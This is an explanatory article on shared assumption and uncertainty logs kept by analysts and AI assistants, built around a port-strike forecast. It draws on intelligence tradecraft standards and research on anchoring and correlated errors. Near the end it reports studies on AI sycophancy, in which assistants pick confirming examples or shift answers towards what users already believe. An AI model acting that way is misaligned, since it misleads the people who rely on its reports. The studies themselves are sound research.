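# Shared Assumption and Uncertainty Logs in Analysis by People and AI Assistants

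## What an assumption and uncertainty log records

An assumption and uncertainty log is a written list of what analysts take for granted in an analysis and what they do not know. They update it as they work. Each entry states one assumption or uncertainty, its basis, the analyst's confidence in it, an owner responsible for it and the date of its next review. Intelligence services, government modellers and project managers have long kept similar records under several names and layouts.

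Analysts now also use AI assistants to write and read these lists. An AI assistant here is a program that runs on a large language model, which is software that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. An analyst can give an assistant the log, ask it for more entries and use the result when making a forecast. A shared log is one that both the analyst and the assistant can read and add to. Their joint judgment is the final conclusion or probability that the analyst reaches with the assistant's help.

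### One worry, five kinds of entry

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to all US intelligence agencies, defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". A key assumption is one that the conclusion cannot stand without. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guide to quality in government analysis, defines uncertainty broadly, to include anything analysts do not know, anything they doubt, and anything whose effect they find hard to judge.

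Three related terms come from project management. A risk is a harmful event that may happen, an issue is a problem that already exists, and a decision is a choice that someone made and someone approved. In practice people mix these up with each other and with assumptions and uncertainties, because a single worry can take any of the five forms. Suppose a strike has closed a port and a team must judge whether it will reopen within 30 days. One member worries that the union's members will vote down any deal their leaders negotiate.

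| Kind of entry | The worry about the vote, as the team would write it |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Members will approve the deal that their leaders sign. |
| Uncertainty | Nobody has polled the members, so we do not know how they would vote. |
| Risk | Members may reject the deal and keep the port shut past day 30. Likelihood low, impact high. The shipping desk will prepare other routes. |
| Issue | Members rejected the deal on day 23, and our forecast is out of date. |
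| Decision | On day 3 the head of the team chose to leave a second vote out of the forecast. |

Whether a team records the worry as an assumption, an uncertainty or a risk affects what a reader does next. An assumption gives the forecaster something definite to reason from, but a hurried reader can mistake it for a fact. An uncertainty keeps the question open but gives the forecaster nothing to calculate with. Only the risk entry includes a plan. Entries also change kind over time, since an assumption that fails becomes an issue, and a team that files the same worry under two headings may count it twice.

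### The Key Assumptions Check

The most direct ancestor of the log in intelligence work is a procedure for finding assumptions in the first place. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, which dates from 2009, teaches analysts a set of structured analytic techniques, meaning set written procedures that make reasoning visible and open to challenge. The CIA offers them as help with complicated events, incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. An online summary of *A Tradecraft Primer* counts twelve techniques, and the Key Assumptions Check comes first among them. Another online guide, *Key Assumptions Check*, sets out the procedure in four steps:

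1. The analysts write down their current conclusion and the reasoning for it, where the whole group can see it.
2. They list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for that reasoning to hold.
3. They challenge each premise. Why must it be true? Does it hold under all conditions?
4. They cut the list down to the premises that really must be true, and ask what information would overturn each one.

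Analysts ask some standard questions as they work through the steps. How confident are we in this assumption, and why? Could it have been true in the past but be less true now? If it proved wrong, would the conclusion change much? They also ask whether a supposed assumption is really a key uncertainty, and if it is, they move the entry to that part of the log. The check is most useful at the start of a project, according to the same guide, but it also suits a group whose views have become fixed after long work on a subject.

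The Primer's example is the search for the Washington-area sniper in 2002. Investigators first pictured a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. In an assumptions check, they would have split this picture into five claims and graded each. It was highly likely that the sniper was male. A credible eyewitness had reported the van, but owners in the suburbs had registered more than 70,000 white vans. The killer turned out to be a Black man who worked with an accomplice and drove a blue Chevrolet Caprice.

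NATO's *Alternative Analysis Handbook* (2017) teaches a closely related procedure, called Key Assumptions Identification, and works through a fuller example. After the 1967 war, Israel held the Sinai Peninsula and defended its side of the Suez Canal with forts and a sand bank ten metres high. It planned for a light garrison to hold the line while the reserves assembled. The handbook identifies eleven assumptions in this plan and judges eight of them key, including that intelligence would give 24 to 48 hours' warning and that Egyptian engineers would need another 24 to 48 hours to get through the sand. When Egypt attacked in 1973, Israel had nine hours' warning, and the engineers used water jets to break through the sand in two hours and opened 81 gaps.

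The NATO handbook sets aside three assumptions, one of which was that Israeli intelligence could tell a false alarm from a real attack. The handbook marks it as not key because the forts seemed to deter Egypt and calling up the reserves had worked during earlier scares. Yet it also reports that Egypt and Syria successfully masked their preparations, which means that Israel could not tell the difference in time. Shortening the list takes judgment, and a team can remove the entry it most needs. Both cases were also written with hindsight, so they show the kind of list the check produces but not whether a team in 1973 or 2002 would have written the same list or acted on it.

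This kind of check takes place in a meeting, and people forget what was said in meetings. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) advises analysts to record their evaluations of evidence as they go, so that they do not favour the latest report or lose sight of earlier doubts. It also tells them to review the quality of their information periodically, to stop assumptions and weak judgments from "becoming fact over time", which is a good reason to give every log entry a review date.

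### Competing hypotheses and project risks

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) starts from the evidence, to counter the habit of picking a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. Analysts draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and mark in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis, inconsistent with it or neutral. They then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The summary of *A Tradecraft Primer* gives the example of the sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, with columns for four possible culprits: a cult, a terrorist group, a political movement and a criminal gang.

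The table makes it easy to spot evidence with no diagnosticity, the power to distinguish one hypothesis from another. A report that mediators in the port strike have booked a hotel for next week fits a quick settlement and a long dispute equally well, so that row doesn't help the analyst choose between them, even if the report is true. The table has no place for the assumptions behind each mark. An analyst who rates a union leader's angry speech as inconsistent with a settlement is assuming that he means it, and that assumption belongs in a log.

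Each row of a project manager's risk register names something that could go wrong and lists its likelihood and impact, often scored from 1 to 5, along with an owner and a planned response. Many teams multiply the two scores to rank the rows. If the port team gives a rejected deal 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, it scores 10 and ranks above an event that scores 6. This method is crude, since a frequent nuisance with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 2 also scores 10. But in a register, unlike in a bare list of assumptions, someone is responsible for each row and the team has to state how much it matters.

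### The British government's log

British government analysts have combined these habits in a standard document, the assumptions log. The Government Analysis Function's guide, first issued in 2015 after a review of how departments checked their models, defines it as a register of assumptions that analysts have assessed for risk and that a suitable governance group or stakeholder has signed off. The assumptions can come from whoever commissioned the analysis or from the analysis itself. For each one, the log should contain a description, a measure of its effect and its reliability, the date, the reason, and the names of whoever made it and whoever signed it off. The guide uses "should" to mean that analysts comply or explain why they did not. Decisions and data each have their own register.

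The same body offers a template for download, with an *Assumptions and decision log guide* that is still an early draft. The template's assumptions sheet has 17 fields. An analyst gives each assumption a number and a description in plain English, then lists the numbers of any other assumptions it depends on. Under "basis", the analyst records why the assumption matters and what makes it seem reasonable, such as historical data, a test or common practice. Where possible, the analyst adds a numerical value and a range around it. In the guide's example, the analyst assumes that the counts in a dataset are accurate to within 5 units and enters this as plus or minus 5.

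Other fields are for upkeep and record the names of internal and external reviewers, the dates of their reviews and the date the next review is due. The last group of fields is for grading. Quality is rated red, amber or green, sensitivity is rated low, medium or high, and a separate scoring guide is used to reach an overall risk score on the same three-step scale. The quality and sensitivity ratings work much like likelihood and impact in a risk register, since a weak assumption that strongly affects the result deserves attention before a weak one that hardly affects it.

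The guide recommends keeping one central copy that everyone on the team can reach. For work in code, it suggests storing the log beside the code in Git, a system that records changes to files, so that there is only one version and a full history of edits. It also states that assumptions "are of little use" without evidence behind them.

The sheet lacks two fields that matter once an assistant can write in it. One is for the author of each assumption, which the AQuA Book says to record. The other is for the probability that the assumption is true. The sheet has a numerical value and a range for the assumed quantity, such as a growth rate of 2%, give or take half a point, but it doesn't record how likely the true figure is to fall inside that range.

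### What American analysts have to state

ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203 governs the finished report and does not require a log, but two of its nine tradecraft standards cover much of what a log would record.

Under ODNI's standard on uncertainty, analysts should state how likely an event is, how confident they are in the basis for that judgment, and the reasons for both. They should say what causes their uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and how far the judgment depends on assumptions. Under its standard on assumptions, they should separate reported information from their own assumptions and conclusions. They should state an assumption explicitly when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important gap in the information, and explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong. Both standards also expect analysts, where appropriate, to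 name indicators, which are observable events that would change the assessment.

The directive also assigns probability ranges to words. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95% and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. It forbids analysts to put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood, because the two are different things. For example, a person can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A log with a single "confidence" column makes the two easy to confuse.

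These rules date from January 2015, and later amendments have not changed them. One amendment, which follows a memorandum of August 2022, deals with the official who hears complaints about bias and political pressure. Another requires yearly training in the standards. Directive 203 appears to remain in force. ODNI's list of *Intelligence Community Directives* still includes it, and ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, of January 2025, refers the whole matter of analytic bias to Directive 203.

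### A log for the closed port

Here is a shared log for the port team's question of whether a port closed by a strike will reopen within 30 days. The strike and its details are fictional. A1 to A3 are assumptions, and U1 is an uncertainty.

| Entry | Held at | Basis | What would undermine or settle it | Written by | Owner, next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. Union leaders and the port operator will sign a deal by day 20. | 90% | Both sides have announced an outline agreement. | Either side leaves the talks. | Analyst | Analyst, day 7 |
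| A2. Members will approve the deal within five days of its signing. | 80% | "Members usually approve deals that their leaders recommend." No source attached. | Branch meetings condemn the terms. | Assistant | Analyst, day 5 |
| A3. The port will take ships again within five days of the vote. | 70% | The operator expects to need three to six days. | Cranes fail their safety inspection. | Analyst | Analyst, day 10 |
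| U1. Will the government order the dockers back to work? | No figure | The ministry has made no statement. | The ministry announces a decision. | Assistant | Analyst, day 7 |

The three assumptions form a chain of 20, 5 and 5 days, which uses all 30 days. The 80% for A2 is the chance that the members vote yes if there is a deal, and the 70% for A3 is the chance of a prompt restart if they have voted yes. None of these percentages is the answer to the team's question. U1 is not part of the chain, because a government order could open the port without a deal.

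In the directive's vocabulary, A1 is "very likely" and A3 is "likely", while A2 falls on the border between the two, which is a good reason to keep the numbers. The authorship column, the one the British template lacks, shows that the assistant supplied A2, and the column beside the percentage shows that nobody has yet checked its basis. Checking here means verification, which is comparing a claim with a source other than the system that made it, so asking the assistant whether it is sure would not count. To verify A2, the analyst would look up how this union's members voted in past disputes.

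The analyst owns all four entries, including the two the assistant wrote. The owner has to notice on day 5 that the branch meetings have gone badly, and has to answer for the entry if nobody notices.

### What changes when an assistant joins

The most obvious change when an AI assistant writes the log is speed. *Key Assumptions Check* describes a 2025 trial in which Scott Roberts ran a finished report on North Korean IT workers through GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. The report was too long for the model to read at once, so his program split it into pieces, asked for the assumptions in each piece and merged the results. This produced about 30 assumptions of "varying quality". Roberts found that the model was good at spotting assumptions but often overlooked evidence elsewhere in the report. Newer models can read much longer documents whole, which may fix that problem. Checking the log would still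 take longer than writing it, because the assistant can list 30 assumptions in moments and a person must then decide whether each one is true, whether it matters and whether the report has already dealt with it.

A long, tidy log can also look like careful thought. In *Judgment Under tempo*, an essay from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Justin Edmondson argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can make it harder for intelligence analysts to withhold judgment. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, is writing about digital systems in general, but his argument applies well to an assistant that fills in a neat table on request, as does his warning that the harm rarely shows up as an immediate error.

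The assistant also reads the log, and everything in it becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next answer. If the analyst has entered 90% for A1 and asks the assistant for a second opinion, the assistant has already seen that figure when it forms its opinion. Likewise, the analyst may open the log and see the assistant's 80% for A2 before judging that assumption. Either one can therefore repeat the other's mistake, which then looks like agreement. In Britain, the Government Analysis Function requires the person who assures an analysis to be independent of the person who did it. An assistant that has read the analyst's figures provides a weak independent check.

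An assumption the assistant logs may not have contributed to the answer it is supposed to explain. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of reopening at 60% and, when the analyst asks for its assumptions, writes A2. The model generated both as text, and nothing guarantees that a belief about union votes helped produce the 60%. The figure might depend more on news stories about other strikes, or on how the analyst phrased the question. People have a milder form of this problem, and the Key Assumptions Check exists because analysts often hold assumptions without knowing it. An assistant's entries are harder to check. The AQuA Book classes AI models in most cases as black boxes, systems whose inner workings nobody can readily see or explain, so an analyst cannot compare the entry with what the model did. If A2 had no part in producing the 60%, correcting A2 may not change the estimate as it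 should.

For these reasons, it helps to know who wrote each entry. According to Federal News Network, ODNI set standard rules in December 2024 for how intelligence agencies cite open and commercial sources, including services that run on AI, in their reports. A "written by" column applies the same practice to a team's working papers.

Anchoring is the pull of a judgment towards a value or claim that a person saw earlier, whether or not it was informative. In a table adapted from the CIA's Primer, NATO describes the symptom as probability estimates that people adjust only in small steps when new information arrives. If the analyst would have put A2 at 55% alone, but sees the assistant's 80% and settles on 70%, that looks like anchoring, provided that the 80% carried no real information. Anchoring can also happen without AI, and ODNI was already warning analysts in 2015 to be alert to the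 influence of existing judgments. Overreliance, a separate error, means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, as the analyst would do by leaving a false claim about past votes in the log.

*Key Assumptions Check* recommends the procedure as a remedy for anchoring, because a team that writes down its view as an assumption can challenge it instead of merely adjusting from it. But a shared log may also cause anchoring, because it shows that view, with a percentage attached, to everyone who opens the file, including the assistant. Some readers will challenge the view and others will start from it, and the log's layout can't determine which will be more common.

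To test whether a shared log helps, researchers can give one to only some of a group of analysts and have them all work with the same assistant on the same questions. The comparison would show whether those with the log reach more accurate joint judgments, or whether they and the assistant make the same mistakes more often. The example of one port can't answer that, because a forecast of 60% is compatible with either outcome. The test needs many questions with known answers, enough to measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often statements prove true. If people are well calibrated, about four in five of the entries they hold at 80% should turn out to be right.

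## The theory of how a shared log changes a judgment

The port team's log lists three assumptions: union leaders will sign a deal by day 20 (90%), members will approve it within five days (80%), and the port will take ships again within another five (70%). The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, or about 50%. A hurried reader may still treat all three as settled, because each looks likely on its own.

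A forecast needs two more numbers. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of reopening within 30 days at 85% if all three assumptions hold, because people might still dispute whether a port with one working berth has reopened. If any assumption fails, the analyst puts the chance at 30%, since the government could order the dockers back, or an early deal could leave time for a slow restart. The forecast is then 0.504 × 85% + 0.496 × 30%, or about 58%, whereas a reader who took the assumptions for facts would answer 85%.

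The same sum shows how much each entry affects the forecast. The forecast equals 30% plus 55 percentage points times the chance that all three assumptions hold. If the probability of A2, the members' approval, should be 55% instead of the assistant's 80%, the forecast drops from 58% to 49%.

### How the assumptions depend on each other

Multiplying the percentages is safe only if the reader knows what they mean. Each percentage in the port log assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and percentages of that kind multiply correctly however closely the events are linked. But the "held at" column doesn't show this, and someone who opens the file later may read each figure as the chance of that step on its own. The product, 0.504, would then be right only if the assumptions were independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chances of the others. That is doubtful here,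 because an angry workforce could delay the deal, vote it down and then go back to work slowly.

If the three figures are separate chances and nothing is known about how the assumptions are linked, the figures allow a wide range of forecasts. The assumptions fail 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. If no two failures coincide, at least one assumption fails 60% of the time, and all three hold only 40% of the time. If the failures overlap as much as possible, A1 and A2 fail only when A3 does, and all three hold 70% of the time. The forecast can therefore be anywhere from 52%, which is below the range ODNI's directive calls "likely", to 68.5%, which is well inside it.

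This is the practical reason for the field in the British template where analysts list which other assumptions each assumption depends on. The port log has no such field. Adding one would narrow the range, provided the analyst also records whether each percentage already allows for the other assumptions.

### Two judges with related errors

Suppose the analyst and the assistant each estimate how many days the port will stay closed, and the team averages their answers. Both are typically wrong by the same amount, s, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always equal. The variance of the average is (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4, so its typical error is s√((1+r)/2). The table shows this typical error when s is 10 days.

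| Correlation of errors, r | Typical error of the average | Fall in each judge's own error needed to match r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 days | none |
| 0.2 | 7.7 days | none |
| 0.5 | 8.7 days | 11% |
| 0.8 | 9.5 days | 18% |
| 1 | 10 days | 23% |

If a shared log raises r, the correlation between two judges' errors, from 0.2 to 0.8, each judge's error has to fall by about 18%, from 10 days to 8.2, for their average to stay as accurate as before. A study that measured only individual accuracy could report a 10% fall in error even though the average had become less accurate.

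A higher correlation is not harmful in itself. Suppose two judges have equally good but entirely separate evidence, so that r is 0 and their average is off by 7.1 days. If each reads all of the other's evidence and uses it properly, they will reach the same estimate, also off by 7.1 days, and their average will be as good as before. Pooling evidence in a log therefore doesn't improve the average if averaging would have combined that evidence anyway. To improve it, the log has to correct mistakes or bring together facts that mean little separately.

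This simple model fails in some ways that matter for logs. It leaves out shared bias. If a wrong entry makes both judges five days too optimistic, averaging does not remove that bias. The model also assumes the judges are equally accurate. If the assistant is typically wrong by 15 days and the analyst by 10, their average is slightly better than the analyst alone when r is 0.2 (9.8 days) but worse when r is 0.8 (11.9 days). Finally, few analysts take the plain average that the model assumes. They read the assistant's answer and then make up their own minds.

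*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models on two sets of questions. The correlation of their errors, r, was 0.216 for the results of 43 social science survey experiments and 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. A correlation of 0.963 would leave almost nothing to gain from averaging the forecasts, but it is a poor measure of shared thinking. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each error would depend only on what happened. An experiment on logs should therefore compare r with and without the log on the same questions, and give little weight to its absolute level.

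Byun and Wilder also tried to lower the correlation by changing the model's instructions, such as by asking it to argue against the obvious view. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task made the correlation negative. They wanted a negative value because, in their theory, an analyst who doesn't know how good an assistant is can still be sure of gaining from it if its answers have at least some link to the truth and its errors are unrelated or opposite to the analyst's. When the errors run the same way, a gain is guaranteed only with a better assistant or a worse analyst, in proportion to the overlap. A log that makes their errors more alike therefore makes it harder for the analyst to know that the assistant is helping.

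### Counting the same evidence twice

The port log's only basis for A1 is that both sides have announced an outline agreement. Suppose the analyst began at even odds that the leaders would sign by day 20, and that such an announcement is three times as likely if they will sign as if they won't. This likelihood ratio of 3 turns even odds into odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

The analyst enters the announcement in the log. The assistant reads it there, makes the same calculation and also answers 75%. If the analyst treats this answer as a second piece of evidence, the odds triple again, to 9 to 1, or 90%, even though there is still only one announcement. The 90% for A1 could have arisen this way, and nobody could tell from the number alone.

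In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person whose only mistake is to treat an AI's answer as independent of their own knowledge. They define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The person is always more accurate with the AI than alone if the overlap is below one half, but less accurate if the overlap is above one half and the AI is weak.

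Suppose the analyst's own evidence is as informative as the background knowledge that everyone starts with, and the overlap is two thirds. Their formulas then imply that the assistant's information must be at least 0.67 times as good as the analyst's to help. If it is more than about 1.11 times as good, the team would do better to use the assistant's answer alone. If the overlap is above three quarters, the pair never does better than its better member.

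A shared log increases the overlap, because the assistant reads what the analyst knows. But the "basis" and "written by" columns also let the analyst see the overlap and discount it, which is hard to do with only an answer. Amin and colleagues suggest that separating new from repeated information in the interface would widen the range in which the pair does best. Their result is purely theoretical and depends on whether people can discount repeated information once they notice it.

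There is some evidence that people can't discount repeated information. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, played people recorded descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Applicant C had four good points and two bad ones, and applicant B had three of each. Without repetition, people rated C at 59 out of 100 and B at 46. When the researchers repeated B's good points and C's bad ones in slightly different words, B led by 56 to 49. B still led, by 60 to 52, when they warned people to ignore repetitions. Listening to a recording is different from reading a table with sources attached, but an assistant that restates the analyst's entries in new words produces the same kind of repetition.

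An assistant can also turn an analyst's own belief into apparent evidence for it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that if an assistant picks examples because they fit what the user has said, even a perfectly rational user who takes them for a fair sample will grow more confident without getting closer to the truth. If asked to support A2, such an assistant would list ballots in which union members voted yes.

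The researchers tested the idea on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Of those who saw further examples from a random list, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who worked with an unmodified GPT-5.1. More people dropped out of the random-list group, which may have inflated its score, but the gap is large. For a log, this means asking for all of the union's past ballots rather than for ballots that support the entry.

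### The weight on the entry seen first

Anchoring can be written as the weight w that an analyst gives to a log entry. If the analyst would have answered p alone, but sees an entry of a and settles on j, then j = wa + (1 − w)p. The analyst who would have put A2 at 55%, but sees the assistant's 80% and settles on 70%, has given the entry a weight of 0.6. This change in A2 moves the port forecast from 49% to 54%.

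Whether 0.6 is a mistake depends on what the assistant's 80% is based on. If the assistant had counted 40 past ballots of this union and the analyst was guessing, a weight above 0.6 would be sensible. If both are unbiased and equally accurate, the best weight is one half. If the assistant's typical error is twice the analyst's and their errors are unrelated, the best weight falls to 0.2. If those errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to zero, because they overlap too much with the analyst's for the assistant's estimate to improve the analyst's own. An entry that repeats the analyst's own view also deserves no weight. In the port log, A2 has no source, so the analyst has no good reason to move 15 points towards it.

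A single answer therefore can't show whether someone has anchored on the log or learned from it. A researcher has to vary the quality of the entries and check whether the weight the reader gives them changes too. A careful reader will give more weight to good entries than to bad ones, while an anchored reader will give similar weight to both. Experiments measure this weight directly for AI output by changing who judges first.

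The weight also links anchoring to the two-judge model. Suppose the analyst and the assistant start with separate evidence and both read the same entry, which comes from a separate source and is as accurate as either of them. If each gives the entry a weight of two thirds, the correlation of their errors rises from 0 to 0.8, and their average is exactly as accurate as if neither had seen it. With a weight of one third, the average's typical error would be 18% lower. But if the entry's typical error is twice theirs, a weight of two thirds nearly doubles the error of the average, and a bad entry does the most harm when everyone starts from it.

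### Why sharing might help

A log entry is easier to challenge than a number in a chat. If the assistant had only answered "about 58%", the analyst would have had nothing to check. Because the log shows entry A2 with no source in its "basis" column, the analyst knows which claim to look up.

Written entries also show exactly where the analyst and the assistant disagree. Suppose the analyst forecasts 49% and the assistant 58%. The log shows that they agree on A1 and A3 and differ only on A2, which the analyst puts at 55% and the assistant at 80%. They could split the difference between their forecasts, but a list of past ballots could settle the disagreement over A2.

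Agreement can hide even more than disagreement does. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) give an example in which two rational people agree from the start but know nothing useful until they compare notes. In the port case, suppose the analyst has heard that most members will tick the first box on the ballot paper, but not what the first box says. The assistant has read the ballot paper and knows that the first box means "reject", but has no information on how anyone will vote. Both put the chance of a yes vote at 50%, though together they could almost rule it out.

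Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement is a sign of accuracy when information has diminishing returns, meaning that each fact is worth less to someone who already knows the other. "Accurate" here means close to what the two parties would conclude from all their information, which may still be wrong. The proof also assumes that both are honest and perfectly rational. The example is a reason for a log to record what each party knows, because two parties may give the same percentage without having shared their most valuable facts.

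Groups of people are bad at this kind of pooling and tend to discuss what they all already know. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which some facts are known to everyone and others to only one member. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes a jury of three. All of them know two pieces of evidence against the suspect, and each knows a different piece in the suspect's favour. Each juror counts two against one and votes guilty, but the full evidence is three to two for acquittal. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports a meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found that groups are eight times less likely to reach the best decision in such tasks than when everyone has all the facts.

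An AI can help with this without knowing the answer. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. In some groups, a language model that could not see the candidates' ratings summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. Accuracy was no different when the model wrote to each member privately rather than to the whole group.

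The summaries in this experiment resemble a shared log, but the prompts and counterarguments do not, and the study can't separate their effects. Greater information sharing doesn't fully explain the results. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators did just as well as those with a shared one, but revealed an average of 1.9, and the difference from 1.7 could be due to chance. Córdova and colleagues note that *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an earlier experiment that also used a model to guide group discussion, increased information sharing without reliably improving decisions.

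Pooling also helps only if the assistant knows something the analyst doesn't. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this as the gain an ideal decision-maker could get by adding the AI's predictions to the person's decisions. They applied a related measure to a study of people trying to spot faked videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. People who had seen the AI's predictions left most of that information unused, and their judgments contained only about 30%.

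Guo and colleagues then asked 421 people to estimate house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. One version of the display highlighted the features where the AI had information that people lacked. That version cut their average error by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for an ordinary explanation of the same AI's estimate. The extra gain is modest, and the researchers built the task so that the AI would have something to add. Still, the result suggests that it is useful to ask what each entry written by an assistant adds to what the analyst already knew.

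### What the Delphi method gets right

The Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, lets people learn from each other while limiting the pressure to agree. Panel members answer a question privately. A facilitator sends them an anonymous summary, they revise their answers, and after two or three rounds the facilitator averages the final figures.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, count the studies that compare the Delphi method with alternatives. Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in one. They beat the simple average of judgments from people who had never communicated in twelve studies, did worse in two and tied in two. The second comparison matters more for a shared log, because it suggests that structured sharing can be worth the loss of independence. But many of these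 studies used students and simplified versions of the method, and Rowe and Wright warn that planned experiments could overturn their advice.

In an experiment of their own, Rowe and Wright gave some panels the average answer, some the members' reasons and some nothing. Accuracy improved most in the panels that received reasons. Their members changed their forecasts less often than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. In terms of the anchoring weight, readers give weight to a bare number whether or not it deserves it, while a reason lets them judge how much to give. A log would apply the same idea by showing the basis of an entry and hiding its percentage until the reader has written down their own.

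A team working with an assistant also has to decide how much of the log to show it. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a version of the Delphi method in which language models serve as both the panel and the facilitator. Users can keep the record of earlier answers between questions to make related estimates consistent, or wipe it to keep each estimate independent. A team faces the same choice when it shares its log with an assistant. One solution is to ask the assistant for its own forecast in a fresh session before showing it the log.

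### Why sharing might hurt

The main argument against a shared log is that it raises the correlation between errors more than it reduces the errors. Many entries also go from the analyst to the assistant's summary and back to the analyst, and are given more weight at each step.

A log can also seem complete when it isn't. Suppose the crane drivers belong to a different union, which has a 20% chance of walking out on its own. None of the four entries mentions them. If nobody allowed for this in the 85%, the chance that everything goes to plan falls from 0.504 to 0.403, and the forecast falls from 58% to 52%. Starting from a blank page, the analyst might have asked who else works at the port. Experiments without AI have found that people often fail to notice what a list omits, and they have little reason to keep looking when an assistant fills in a tidy table in seconds.

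Finally, people may check less, because an entry with an owner and a review date looks as if someone has already dealt with it. They may also check the wrong entries, since a busy analyst will look up the ones that seem odd.

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that checking surprising answers more often than expected ones can reward flattery. In their economic model, a company wants its AI to look as reliable as it advertises, and users don't know how reliable it really is. If the difference in checking rates is large enough, the company's best policy is to shift some answers towards what users already believe. Checking all answers at the same rate doesn't produce honest answers either, because the company's best policy is then to exaggerate in the other direction, away from what users believe. The model doesn't cover logs, but a log gives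 the assistant an unusually clear statement of what its user believes.

### Predictions that an experiment could test

Each of these arguments predicts something that researchers could observe by giving a shared log to only some of the analysts in a trial.

| Argument | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing exposes errors | Plant false claims in the log for one group and in the assistant's ordinary answers for another. | The group with the log catches more of them and corrects its forecasts by the right amount. |
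| Sharing pools information | Give the analyst and the assistant different facts on some questions and the same facts on others. | The log improves accuracy mainly where the facts differ. |
| Sharing makes disagreement precise | After separate forecasts, show some analysts only the assistant's number and others its entries with reasons. | Analysts who see the entries change their forecasts less often, but more often towards the truth. |
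| Sharing correlates errors | Measure each party's own error and the correlation, with and without the log. | The correlation rises, and individual errors fall by less than the break-even amount. |
| A log looks complete | Leave one decisive assumption out of the log. | Analysts with the log name the missing assumption less often than analysts with no log. |
| People check less | Record which claims analysts look up in outside sources. | Analysts with the log look up fewer claims, especially those that match their first view. |

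Several of these could be true at once. A log might help people catch false entries but also stop them from thinking of missing ones. Its overall effect would then depend on which kind of error was more common in their work.

Another test would help separate anchoring from other possible causes of harm. Researchers could have the analyst and the assistant each write their own entries and percentages before seeing the other's, then merge the two lists. If the harm comes mainly from starting with someone else's number, this version should keep most of the benefit of sharing and avoid most of the harm. If it does no better than an ordinary shared log, the harm has another cause, perhaps missing entries or claims that nobody checks.

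## Experiments on structured techniques without AI

Psychologists and defence researchers were testing whether written procedures improve people's judgment long before analysts had AI assistants. They have mostly studied Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An ACH table resembles a log in that people write their reasoning in rows, grade each row and then draw a conclusion from what they have written.

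### How ACH scores evidence

Richards Heuer, the CIA analyst who devised ACH, wanted analysts to judge each hypothesis by the evidence against it and to ignore the evidence for it. The idea comes from the philosophy of science, where a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Evidence about a forecast is rarely that conclusive. For example, an angry speech by a union leader makes a settlement slightly less likely but doesn't rule it out.

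Suppose the port team has three items of evidence and two hypotheses: the port will reopen within 30 days, or it will stay closed for longer. The table's second column gives each item's likelihood ratio in favour of reopening.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Reopens within 30 days | Stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A union leader gives an angry speech. | 0.8 | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The strikers extend their picket rota. | 0.8 | Inconsistent | Consistent |
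| The union prints ballot papers for a vote on a deal. | 20 | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Result | 12.8 (product) | 2 inconsistencies | 1 inconsistency |

An analyst who counts inconsistencies will favour a longer closure. Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the starting odds by each likelihood ratio, gives the opposite answer. If the starting odds are even and the three items are independent, the odds of reopening become 0.8 × 0.8 × 20, or 12.8 to 1, a probability of about 93%.

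The count goes wrong because it gives two weak hints more weight than one strong piece of evidence. It also leaves out the base rate, which is how often strikes like this one end within 30 days. If three in four last longer, the odds start at 1 to 3 and the probability of reopening is 81% instead of 93%, but the ACH score is the same in both cases.

### Weighted scores

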